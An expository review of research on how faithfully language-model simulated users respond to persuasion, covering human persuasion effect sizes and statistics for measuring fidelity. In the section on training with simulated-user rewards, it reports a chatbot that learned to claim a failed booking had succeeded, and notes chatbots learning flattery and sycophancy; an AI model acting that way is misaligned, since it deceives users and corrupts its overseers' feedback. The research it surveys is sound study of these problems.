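# How Faithfully Language-Model Simulated Users Respond to Persuasion

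## Simulated users and what it means to influence them

A simulated user is a language model that plays a human user. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they work by taking in text and producing a continuation of it. A developer instructs the model to act as a customer, a patient or a voter, then has it converse with another program, usually a chatbot whose builders want to know how well it works with people. The simulated user writes that person's messages, and may also have to state their opinions and score the chatbot's answers.

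The instructions can be very short. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. A prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) tells the model that it is "role-playing as a human USER", gives it a goal for the conversation and warns it against too much detail. Some versions add a line about personality, such as an instruction to be impatient. The description of whom to play is called the persona, and it can be much more detailed. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wrote a persona for each of 391 British survey participants, using their age, gender, education and work, a ten-question personality test, and their own opinion on the topic under discussion. A simulated user that represents a specific real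 person is called a digital twin.

In persuasion research, the persuader tries to change the mind of the target, and either can be a person or a model. The target's stance is its position on a statement, expressed as a number on an agreement scale. Pohl and colleagues used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), while Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used one from 0 to 100 in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. The belief update is the stance after an influence attempt minus the stance before it. Persuadability is a broader term for how readily, how far and by what means a target changes under influence. A simulated user's fidelity is the extent to which its responses match those of the people it stands for.

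### How chat models are made, and why they may play people badly

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts the next word well. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing, including rants and half-finished questions. In preference training, people compare or score candidate replies, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the favoured ones more likely. The resulting chat model is polite, thorough and cooperative.

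Human users type as little as they can, reveal what they want bit by bit, and leave without saying goodbye. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 on several hundred thousand real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side. Versions that started from the base model came closer to real users' messages than versions that started from the chat model. They also report that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when a conventionally prompted model played the user, but 57.4% when the purpose-built one did.

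Later results support a weaker version of that last claim. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks and found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a judge model assessed how well simulators passed for a particular real user, and GPT-5 and the very large Qwen3.5-397B did little better than an 8-billion-parameter model.

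This mainly concerns how simulated users write and behave in conversation. It is less clear whether preference training also distorts how they change their opinions. Pohl and colleagues tested successive training snapshots of OLMo 3, an open model family, and found no general trend towards better or worse simulated belief updates as training went on. Assistant training therefore explains the tidy, obliging messages better than it explains errors in how simulated users' opinions shift.

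One result also favours simulated users. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, asked people to describe themselves, gave those descriptions to simulated clients, and had the same persuader talk to both. The persuader scored about as well against the simulated clients as against the real ones. But a judge model assigned the scores by reading the conversations, so they don't show whether the people's opinions changed as those of their simulated counterparts did.

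### Three uses that depend on persuadability

Researchers in three lines of work rely on simulated users to respond to influence as people do. For many other purposes, this hardly matters. For example, a developer testing whether a chatbot can rebook a flight just needs a simulated customer with a flight to rebook.

One use of simulated users is to test how persuasive a chatbot is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful kind, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the makers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation. Testing on people is slow and expensive, and some useful tests, such as attempted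 fraud, are hard to justify. Replacing the person with a second model avoids both problems. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapts nine published automated methods to a common set-up, and in seven of them the persuader tries to influence another model. In one, the chatbot urges a simulated person to eat less meat; in another, it plays a con artist who begs for a donation.

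Another use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives a score for each (the reward), and shifts towards whatever scored well. Simulated users can supply the score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct adopt the user's point of view and rate each chatbot message from 1 to 10 in most of their settings. They took the probability $p(r)$ that the model assigned to every rating $r$ and used the average,

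$$R = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r \, p(r),$$

as the reward. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations then served as "thumbs up" examples and the worst sixteenth as "thumbs down", the chatbot trained on both, and the cycle began again. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants that learned from rewards produced by the simulated user itself outperformed assistants that learned from a separate judge model's scores, at a much lower computing cost. That is a practical reason to expect more of this kind of training.

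Social scientists use simulated users in a third way, as stand-ins for study participants. Simulated participants are cheap and quick to run, and researchers can use them in experiments that an ethics committee would reject or that would be impossible to arrange with people, such as changing the rules of an entire social network to see whether its members grow more polarised. In a typical simulation of this kind, many models exchange messages on a topic, each updates its stance, and the new stances shape the next round of messages.

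### Four things that can change: the case of Dana

"Influence" covers several different effects, and an invented user makes them easier to separate. Dana is 46 and runs the payroll at a haulage firm. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everybody, whether or not they work, and Dana doubts its merits mainly because she expects half the country to stop working. She disagrees with "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", one of the statements Pohl and colleagues put to their participants, so her stance is −1. She spends ten minutes with a chatbot whose operator has told it to argue for the policy.

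A belief is something Dana takes to be true. Suppose she thinks one person in two would quit their job, but after the chatbot describes a pilot scheme in which most recipients kept theirs, she thinks one in ten would. This weakens her objection somewhat, and when asked about the statement again she answers 0, a belief update of +1.

A preference is what Dana wants, or how she ranks the options. Suppose instead that the pilot scheme doesn't persuade her and she still expects half the country to quit. But the chatbot asks about her sister, who spent years without savings, and by the end Dana cares more about security than about the cost. Offered a tax cut or a basic income, she would now take the basic income. Her stance again goes from −1 to 0, this time because her preference changed, since her view of what should be done depends on both what she believes and what she wants. Persuasion studies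 mostly record both cases as belief change. That is harmless when measuring how far people move, but less so when judging whether a simulated user moved for the same reason a person would.

A rating is the score Dana gives the chatbot. She may give it 9 out of 10 because it was patient and explained things clearly, but stay at −1. Or she may move to +1 but give it a 3 because she felt pressured.

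Outward agreement is only what Dana says in the conversation. If she types "Fair enough, you've got a point" because she has to get back to her cooking, her stance is still −1 the next morning.

Studies with people measure these with separate questions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rerated the statement they had discussed after the chat ended, and only then evaluated the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues recorded belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then asked participants to commit in principle and to commit money, reasoning that a changed answer and a changed action are different outcomes.

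Stance, rating and politeness are harder to separate in a simulated Dana. A real person has opinions before the chat and will have them afterwards, but a simulated user's stance, rating and polite remarks are all text that one model generates from one prompt and one transcript. If the model has written "fair enough" in Dana's name, it reads those words when it is next asked for her stance, and its answer may simply follow from them. According to *HumanLM* (2026), existing simulated users mostly imitate the surface patterns and style of people's language and fail to reflect the underlying beliefs and emotions. For a simulated user, then, "belief" can only mean the stance the model reports when asked, and the question has to be asked with some care for that stance to be more informative than outward agreement.

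Automated tests differ in which of the four they measure. Among the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, one records a change in stated intention, another a change in stance, and another how many dollars the target hands over. One uses a judge model's rating of how effective the attempt was, which does not measure a change in the target. The methods ranked the same fifteen chatbots quite differently. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable methods was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Every method that needed a simulated target used the same one, so the disagreement must have other causes. Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute it partly to the tasks and partly to chatbots that refuse the manipulative ones.

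### Errors in both directions

A simulated user who gives way too easily makes any persuader look good, and weak persuaders gain the most. Moore and colleagues built a deliberately weak persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the statement was true (or false, if its task was to argue against it). They ranked it against five current models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The repeater came second of six when the simulated user was an ordinary prompted model, and first when the prompt also described how the user's beliefs were related. It came last only when a separate probability calculation updated the user's beliefs after each message. No human participants faced the repeater, so the view that it belongs last is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The experiment does show that the choice of simulated user can determine whether a persuader ranks first or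 last.

Such an error produces a wrong number in a test, but it does more harm in training, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward and will find weaknesses that a tester might miss. If the simulated Dana gives high marks to a chatbot that flatters her, the chatbot learns to flatter. Models already tend to agree with whoever is speaking to them (sycophancy), and some experimenters deliberately write simulated users who can be won over by manipulation (gameable users). Even a sensible simulated user can reward deception. In one of the settings that Williams and colleagues built, the chatbot's booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the failure earned poor ratings, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A real customer would probably also have rated the lie well, until discovering on the day of the flight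 that there was no booking.

Training against an unfaithful simulated user can also raise an assistant's training scores without making it better for real users. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against different simulated users, all versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, and then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against a role-playing model improved on its training scores, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, about chance. The figure was 58% for the assistant trained against a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages. The study was about general helpfulness, with judge models supplying the reward, so it shows that unrealistic replies can make training less effective but doesn't directly test persuasion.

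If a simulated Dana never changes her mind, every chatbot that talks to her appears harmless. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that Gemini 3 Pro could shift both beliefs and behaviour relative to reading information cards alone. If they had used simulated users who always kept their opening stance, the same model would have appeared harmless. A training penalty for influencing people through manipulation would also fail, because it would never apply. A social scientist using such simulated users would conclude that a public campaign was useless when it might have worked.

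The same simulated user can show both errors. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, half of the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half saw the opposite, that there should be none. After people read three comments from Reddit, their support for the policy fell by similar amounts under either wording, 0.43 and 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash, playing the same people from their real starting stances, lowered its support by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour and by 0.05 when it was against. The average over both wordings is about 0.3, close enough to the human 0.4 that a researcher who looked only at the average could miss both errors.

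## How much real people move under persuasion

To tell whether a simulated user is persuaded too easily or not easily enough, a researcher has to know how far real people move in the same situation. Several large experiments since 2024 have measured this, most of them using a language model as the persuader and paid volunteers as the targets.

### The before-and-after experiment

In nearly all of these experiments, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group, which talks to a persuader or reads a persuasive message, or to a control group, which does neither. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

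Studies use a control group because people's answers shift between two askings even when nobody argues with them. People reconsider or place the slider slightly differently, and those whose first answer was extreme tend to give a milder one the second time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which kept both groups similarly occupied. Control participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page.

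Suppose four people talk to a chatbot that argues for a basic income, and their stances go from 20, 35, 45 and 60 to 20, 35, 65 and 80. Four others chat about recycling and go from 25, 35, 45 and 55 to 27, 35, 45 and 57. Both groups start with an average of 40. Afterwards the averages are 50 and 41, so

$$\text{effect} = 50 - 41 = 9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Because the two groups start with the same average stance, this equals the treated group's average belief update (10) minus the control group's (1). Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average, so researchers usually fit a regression that predicts final stance from opening stance, issue and group, and report the coefficient for group.

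A percentage point here is one step on the agreement scale. An effect of 9 does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, and in the example half of the treated people did not move. Effects on other scales need converting. Participants in Pohl and colleagues' study moved by about 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, which is a tenth of its length, or 10 points out of 100.

### How far people move on average

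The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Across 707 issues, the model argued for a fixed side using one of eight strategies. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their basic pay, but stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. The conversations moved people 9.4 points on average, and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed with the statement at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than a 200-word message it had written.

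American experiments produced smaller effects. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against participants' existing opinions on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people), and moved their stances by about 2.5 to 4 points. A six-turn conversation did no better than a single generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. The psychologist David Rand told Scientific American that, in a study of more than 2,000 Americans, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved people's preference by "a couple of percentage points". Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

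The topics may explain part of the gap. Immigration and presidential candidates divide Americans along party lines, while the British researchers chose their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to move in either direction. Whatever the reason, there is no single human figure for a simulated user to match, so the fair comparison is with people who discussed the same issue with a similar persuader for about as long.

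Beliefs about facts can move as much as opinions on policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own theory with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, not 20 points. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported a fall of 12.1 points from a starting average of 55, or 22%.

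The 2026 British experiments also show how much the persuader matters. Three of the four measured opinions on ten UK policy statements, with 4,055 targets in all. Hackenburg and his co-workers matched targets with several kinds of human persuaders or with current models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without telling the targets which they had. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

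| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching on the AI's methods | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 of live practice | 9.7 |
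| AI models | A prompt to argue with information | About 13 |

Some neighbouring rows are too close to separate, and coaching made no statistically significant difference. But the top and bottom rows are far apart, which gives a human ranking of persuaders that Moore and colleagues lacked when they tested their persuader that only repeated itself. A simulated user ought to move about three times as far when talking to the models as when talking to the random online workers.

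### Different people behind the same average

Costello and Pelrine's team asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued against the theory to some people and for it to others. Belief fell by an average of 12.1 points among those who heard the case against their theory and rose by an average of 13.6 among those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory moved more people, but mostly by small amounts. Large changes were more common with debunking, which moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

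The debunking moved participants unevenly. The 16% must have contributed at least 6.4 of the 12.1 points, so everyone else moved by no more than about 7 points on average. A simulated user that always shifted 12 or 13 points could match both averages but would respond like few of the participants.

Many people also move without changing sides. In the 2026 British experiments, just over half of the targets who at first opposed their statement still did not support it after talking to a model. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the kind. Most participants in the 2024 conspiracy study also still believed their theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, though the study is often cited as a success for chatbots.

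*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion by choices instead of ratings. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader. The persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People paired with Claude chose the answer it argued for 67.5% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 10% to 100%.

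Part of that range is due to chance. If every quiz taker had been equally persuadable, ten yes-or-no outcomes would still have produced a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 15 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 20, so people do differ in persuadability, but by less than the raw range suggests.

The same caution applies to one person's before-and-after difference. A control group shows how much of the average change would have happened anyway, but not how much of Dana's would have. A digital twin that fails to copy her change may misrepresent how persuadable she is, or it may only have missed how she happened to set the slider that day.

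### What remains weeks and months later

A month after the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the effect was still there after two months.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back all the targets of their 2026 experiments that September. Of these, 2,782 people rated their policy statements again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation (usually 10). The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

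These figures suggest that people lose most of the change early and the rest slowly. If they lost 60% of what remained every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 14% was. This inference is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, and the 1.9 could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3.

An ordinary simulated user probably would not reproduce this. If the conversation is still in its prompt when the researcher asks again, the model can still read every argument. If the researcher removes the conversation, only the persona is left. Neither case resembles a person who has kept about a seventh of the change and forgotten most of the reasons.

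Counter-arguments can also undo the change immediately. After the experiment that promoted conspiracy theories, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. One participant in a later experiment of the series began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for it, and fell to 10% after the correction. The averages did not show belief perseverance, people's tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited, but the researchers measured belief immediately after the rebuttal.

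### Growing wary of a persuader

On the first quiz question, participants followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than others followed a human persuader, but Claude's influence then fell by about 1 point per question. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question. Human persuaders' influence did not decline over the quiz.

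About three quarters of the decline came from questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the person had noticed Claude was wrong. These people followed Claude 60.5% of the time from then on, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the corresponding rates were 60.0% and 59.1%, which suggests that the gap with Claude didn't arise simply because these people knew more and would have resisted anyone.

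These analyses were exploratory and the quiz covered one session, but the behaviour is familiar. People judge an argument partly by how the last one turned out, even on a different subject. To reproduce this, a simulated user would have to let a bad impression of the persuader on one topic count against them on the next.

### Weaknesses in the human figures

The participants in these experiments are mostly workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. The British experiments excluded people who failed a writing or engagement check, and those who remained had agreed to spend several minutes on a political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would not opt in may respond differently, and they doubt that such long, attentive conversations would be easy to bring about outside a paid survey. The figures therefore probably overstate how much one conversation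 moves a distracted member of the public. They are a reasonable benchmark for a simulated survey participant, but a more doubtful one for a simulated customer who comes across a sales bot.

Participants may also guess the study's purpose. Someone who rates a statement, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then sees it again can tell what the researchers are looking for, and may change their rating to please them. A control group that talked about something else gets no such hint, so it can't correct for this. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that lasted, but it has little bearing on the 11 that did not. The comparison between persuaders is safer, because participants have the same reason to please the researchers whoever is arguing.

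The quiz provides stronger evidence that people were really persuaded, because giving a wrong answer out of politeness would reduce their earnings. People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. On questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy dropped to 55.1%, and quiz takers earned less.

Persuasion can also affect what people report differently from what they do. In the conspiracy experiments, promoting a theory and debunking it moved belief by similar amounts, but when participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking changed the posts considerably and promotion hardly at all. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore included real petition signatures and donations among its outcomes. In the last of the 2026 British experiments, targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked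 to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, with a new £1 to divide, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

Most published effects describe a person's stance within minutes of one conversation. Because each person's stance is measured only twice, researchers can't tell which message changed it. They would need to record beliefs turn by turn. These measurements also don't show what happens when someone returns to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might grow wary, as the quiz takers did. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this for future experiments.

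## Measuring whether a simulated user responds as a person would

Researchers can compare human and simulated results for the same conversation in several ways, and a simulated user can do well on one comparison and badly on another. To make an exact claim of fidelity, a researcher therefore has to specify the response it covers (here, mostly the belief update), the level at which the responses match, the measure of mismatch, and the score that real people would get on that measure.

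| Level | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Average change | The mean belief update of the simulated group and of the people |
| Distribution of changes | How many targets stay put, move a little or move a lot, and in which direction |
| Person by person | Each simulated user's update and that of the particular person it represents |
| Path | When the stance moves during the conversation, and whether it moves back |
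| Reasons | Which arguments and circumstances produce the change |
| Ranking of persuaders | Which persuaders turn out more and less effective |

Most published studies that use models to predict people's answers check only the average answer to each question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found 52 such studies, of which 35 checked only this average, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with individual participants' answers.

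### Five formulas and six people

Let $h_i$ be the final stance of person $i$, and $m_i$ the final stance of the simulated user who plays that person. If both start from the same stance, the gap between their final stances is also the gap between their belief updates. The mean paired difference is

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i),$$

and the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i - m_i|.$$

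Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean paired difference but add up in the mean absolute error.

The spread of changes is the standard deviation of the belief updates $d_i$ around their average $\bar d$,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

which the researcher calculates once for the people and once for the simulated users. The Wasserstein distance compares the two whole distributions. If $F_h(k)$ is the share of people whose final stance is $k$ or lower, and $F_m(k)$ the same share for the simulated users, then on a scale with steps of one point

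$$W = \sum_{k}|F_h(k) - F_m(k)|.$$

This is the smallest average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set, regardless of who gave which answer.

Spearman's correlation measures whether the simulated users fall in the same order as the people. The researcher ranks the people by their stance ($r_i$) and the simulated users by theirs ($q_i$), gives ties their average rank, and computes

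$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2 \, \sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

Suppose six people start at 0 on a scale from −2 to +2. After a conversation, four are still at 0, one is at +2 and one is at −2. Simulator A moves everyone by one point, alternately up and down. Simulator B leaves everyone at 0. Simulator C puts the right number of people at each score but gives the +2 and the −2 to the wrong people.

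| | People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final stances | 0, 0, 0, 0, +2, −2 | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean paired difference | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Spread of changes | 1.15 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | | 0.58 | undefined | 0 |

All three have a mean paired difference of zero. A is off by one point for all six people, so its mean absolute error is 6/6. B is right about the four people whose views didn't change and off by two points for the other two, so its error is 4/6. B, which cannot be persuaded, therefore has both the smaller error and the smaller Wasserstein distance.

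This problem is general because the median is the single guess with the lowest mean absolute error, and the median update is zero when most people keep their stance. Any study of persuasion that reports this error should also report the error of a baseline that always predicts no change. A isn't a good simulator either, since it predicted changes for four people who kept their stance, but it predicted the right direction for both people who changed, and only the correlation reflects that. C doesn't help identify who changed.

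Real simulators behave similarly. Ahn and colleagues compared models' predictions from four public datasets with a baseline that ignored the person and guessed other participants' average answer to the question. The baseline was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. After they subtracted each question's average, the models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining variation. The models in the main comparison ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the one dataset that included them. The models were predicting survey answers, and changes of mind may well be harder to predict.

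Improving a simulator at one level can also make it worse at another. Ahn and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less than half as much of what set one person's answer to a particular question apart. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gave models increasingly detailed profiles of the people they played, and in 26% of the steps accuracy about individuals and the match with the whole population moved in opposite directions. In the belief-update experiment by Pohl and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest mean paired difference of six models but the second-largest mean absolute error.

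### Paths, reasons and rankings

Two targets can end in the same place by different routes. Suppose a person starts at 30 out of 100 and reports 60, 50 and 45 after three messages, while the simulated user reports 35, 40 and 45. Both belief updates are +15. To compare the paths, a researcher averages the absolute gap over the turns as well as over the people,

$$\text{path error} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_{i,t} - m_{i,t}|,$$

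which in this case is (25 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 12 points. The difference matters if the test conversation is shorter than the real one. After one message this person has moved 30 points and the simulated user only 5.

People's stances change over a conversation in patterns that can be compared with a simulated user's. Moore and colleagues asked people for their stance after each of GPT-5's messages and sorted 84 of the resulting paths into two groups. The 44 people in one group hardly moved and ended about 4 points nearer the persuader's side. The 40 in the other moved a long way early, then partly back, and ended about 44 points nearer. The groups differ mainly in how far people moved, so they are less useful for checking the timing of finer changes. Asking after every message may also affect the answers, because people may try to stay consistent.

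Reasons are harder to compare, because a model's account of why it changed its mind is weak evidence. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point to research in which models' explanations left out parts of the prompt that were shown to have changed their answers. The better test is to vary one thing at a time for both people and simulated users. If evidence moves people 6 points further than flattery does, it should do the same for simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies this idea by comparing how real and simulated users' feedback changes after the assistant makes a mistake. When targets only choose the more convincing of two arguments, a score such as Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

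A simulator can match people's average answers but still misrepresent how those answers depend on factors such as age or party. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites a comparison in which simulated respondents' average answers were fairly accurate, but the regression coefficients, which measure this dependence, were substantially different.

To check whether a simulator ranks persuaders as people do, a researcher can compute Spearman's correlation across persuaders instead of across people. A simulator that triples every human effect would have a perfect correlation of 1, so it could identify the most persuasive of several chatbots but would not show how dangerous that chatbot is. Such exaggeration occurs in practice. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), a study of messages about environmental behaviour, found that one type of message raised people's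 reported sharing of information by 0.004, from a starting level of 0.517, but raised that of two kinds of simulated participants by 0.024 and 0.181.

Simulated users can also match a group's ranking while poorly predicting the rankings of its members. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play the same people. The simulated group's preferences correlated with the human group's at 0.98 or 0.99, depending on whether the simulated users held their own conversations or read the real ones. For individuals, Kendall's tau (the share of chatbot pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.11 for simulated users who held their own conversations and 0.22 for those who read the person's. That is, they put about 56% and 61% of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%.

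The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are also based on only four chatbots. A simulator that ranked four chatbots at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right. Testing whether a simulator ranks persuaders as people do requires more than four, including some that people are known to find unpersuasive.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean a match

Studies often report that simulated and human results "did not differ significantly" and treat this as a match. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap. It can be high because the gap is tiny or because the study is small or noisy.

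Suppose 50 people talk to a persuader, 50 talk about something else, and belief updates have a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. The persuader's estimated effect is 6 points on people and 12 points on simulated users, with enough simulated runs that the uncertainty in the second estimate is negligible. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary from one study to the next, is $\sqrt{20^2/50 + 20^2/50} = 4$ points. The 6-point gap is 1.5 standard errors (p = 0.13), so it isn't statistically significant even though the estimated effect on simulated users is twice as large.

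An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest gap that would be harmless for the purpose. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out the version known as two one-sided tests. Its null hypothesis is that the simulators are unfaithful,

$$H_0: |\delta_{\text{sim}} - \delta_{\text{human}}| \geq \varepsilon,$$

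where each $\delta$ is a persuasion effect. If $D$ is the observed gap between the effects and $\sigma_D$ its standard error, the researcher may claim equivalence only if

$$\frac{D-\varepsilon}{\sigma_D} < -z_\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{D+\varepsilon}{\sigma_D} > z_\alpha,$$

with $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for the usual 5% threshold. This amounts to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lie entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. In the example that interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, so no sensible margin would allow a claim of equivalence.

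*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators* suggests a margin of 0.01 for answers between 0 and 1, or one point out of 100. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which deals with models that label data, instead sets the margin at a fraction of the usual disagreement between people. For tests of persuaders, the margin should be smaller than the differences the test has to detect. In the British experiments of 2026, elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random online workers did, so the largest useful margin is about 3 points.

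With the same standard deviation of 20, a study needs about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 3 points when the true effects are identical. A margin of one point would take almost 7,000 per group. Adding simulated users doesn't reduce these numbers, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human data.

Even with a large sample, a significance test can miss differences it isn't suited to detect. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had about a thousand answers per model, and two Llama models' opening stances did not differ significantly from people's. Yet their Wasserstein distance from the human answers was more than four times the distance between two random halves of the human sample. The significance test mainly detects a shift up or down, so it can miss a difference in the shape of the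 distribution.

### The score that real people would get

People's answers change when they are asked the same question again, so the fair standard for a simulator is how well other people, or the same person at another time, would do at the same task.

Comparing two random halves of a human sample provides this standard for distributions. For individuals, the best evidence comes from asking the same people the same questions again. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues used, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average, 61.2% of the remaining variation was stable between the two occasions and the rest was noise, so no simulator could explain more than that. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions explained 5.3%, about 9% of what was possible. Most of its error therefore came from failing to predict stable differences between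 people.

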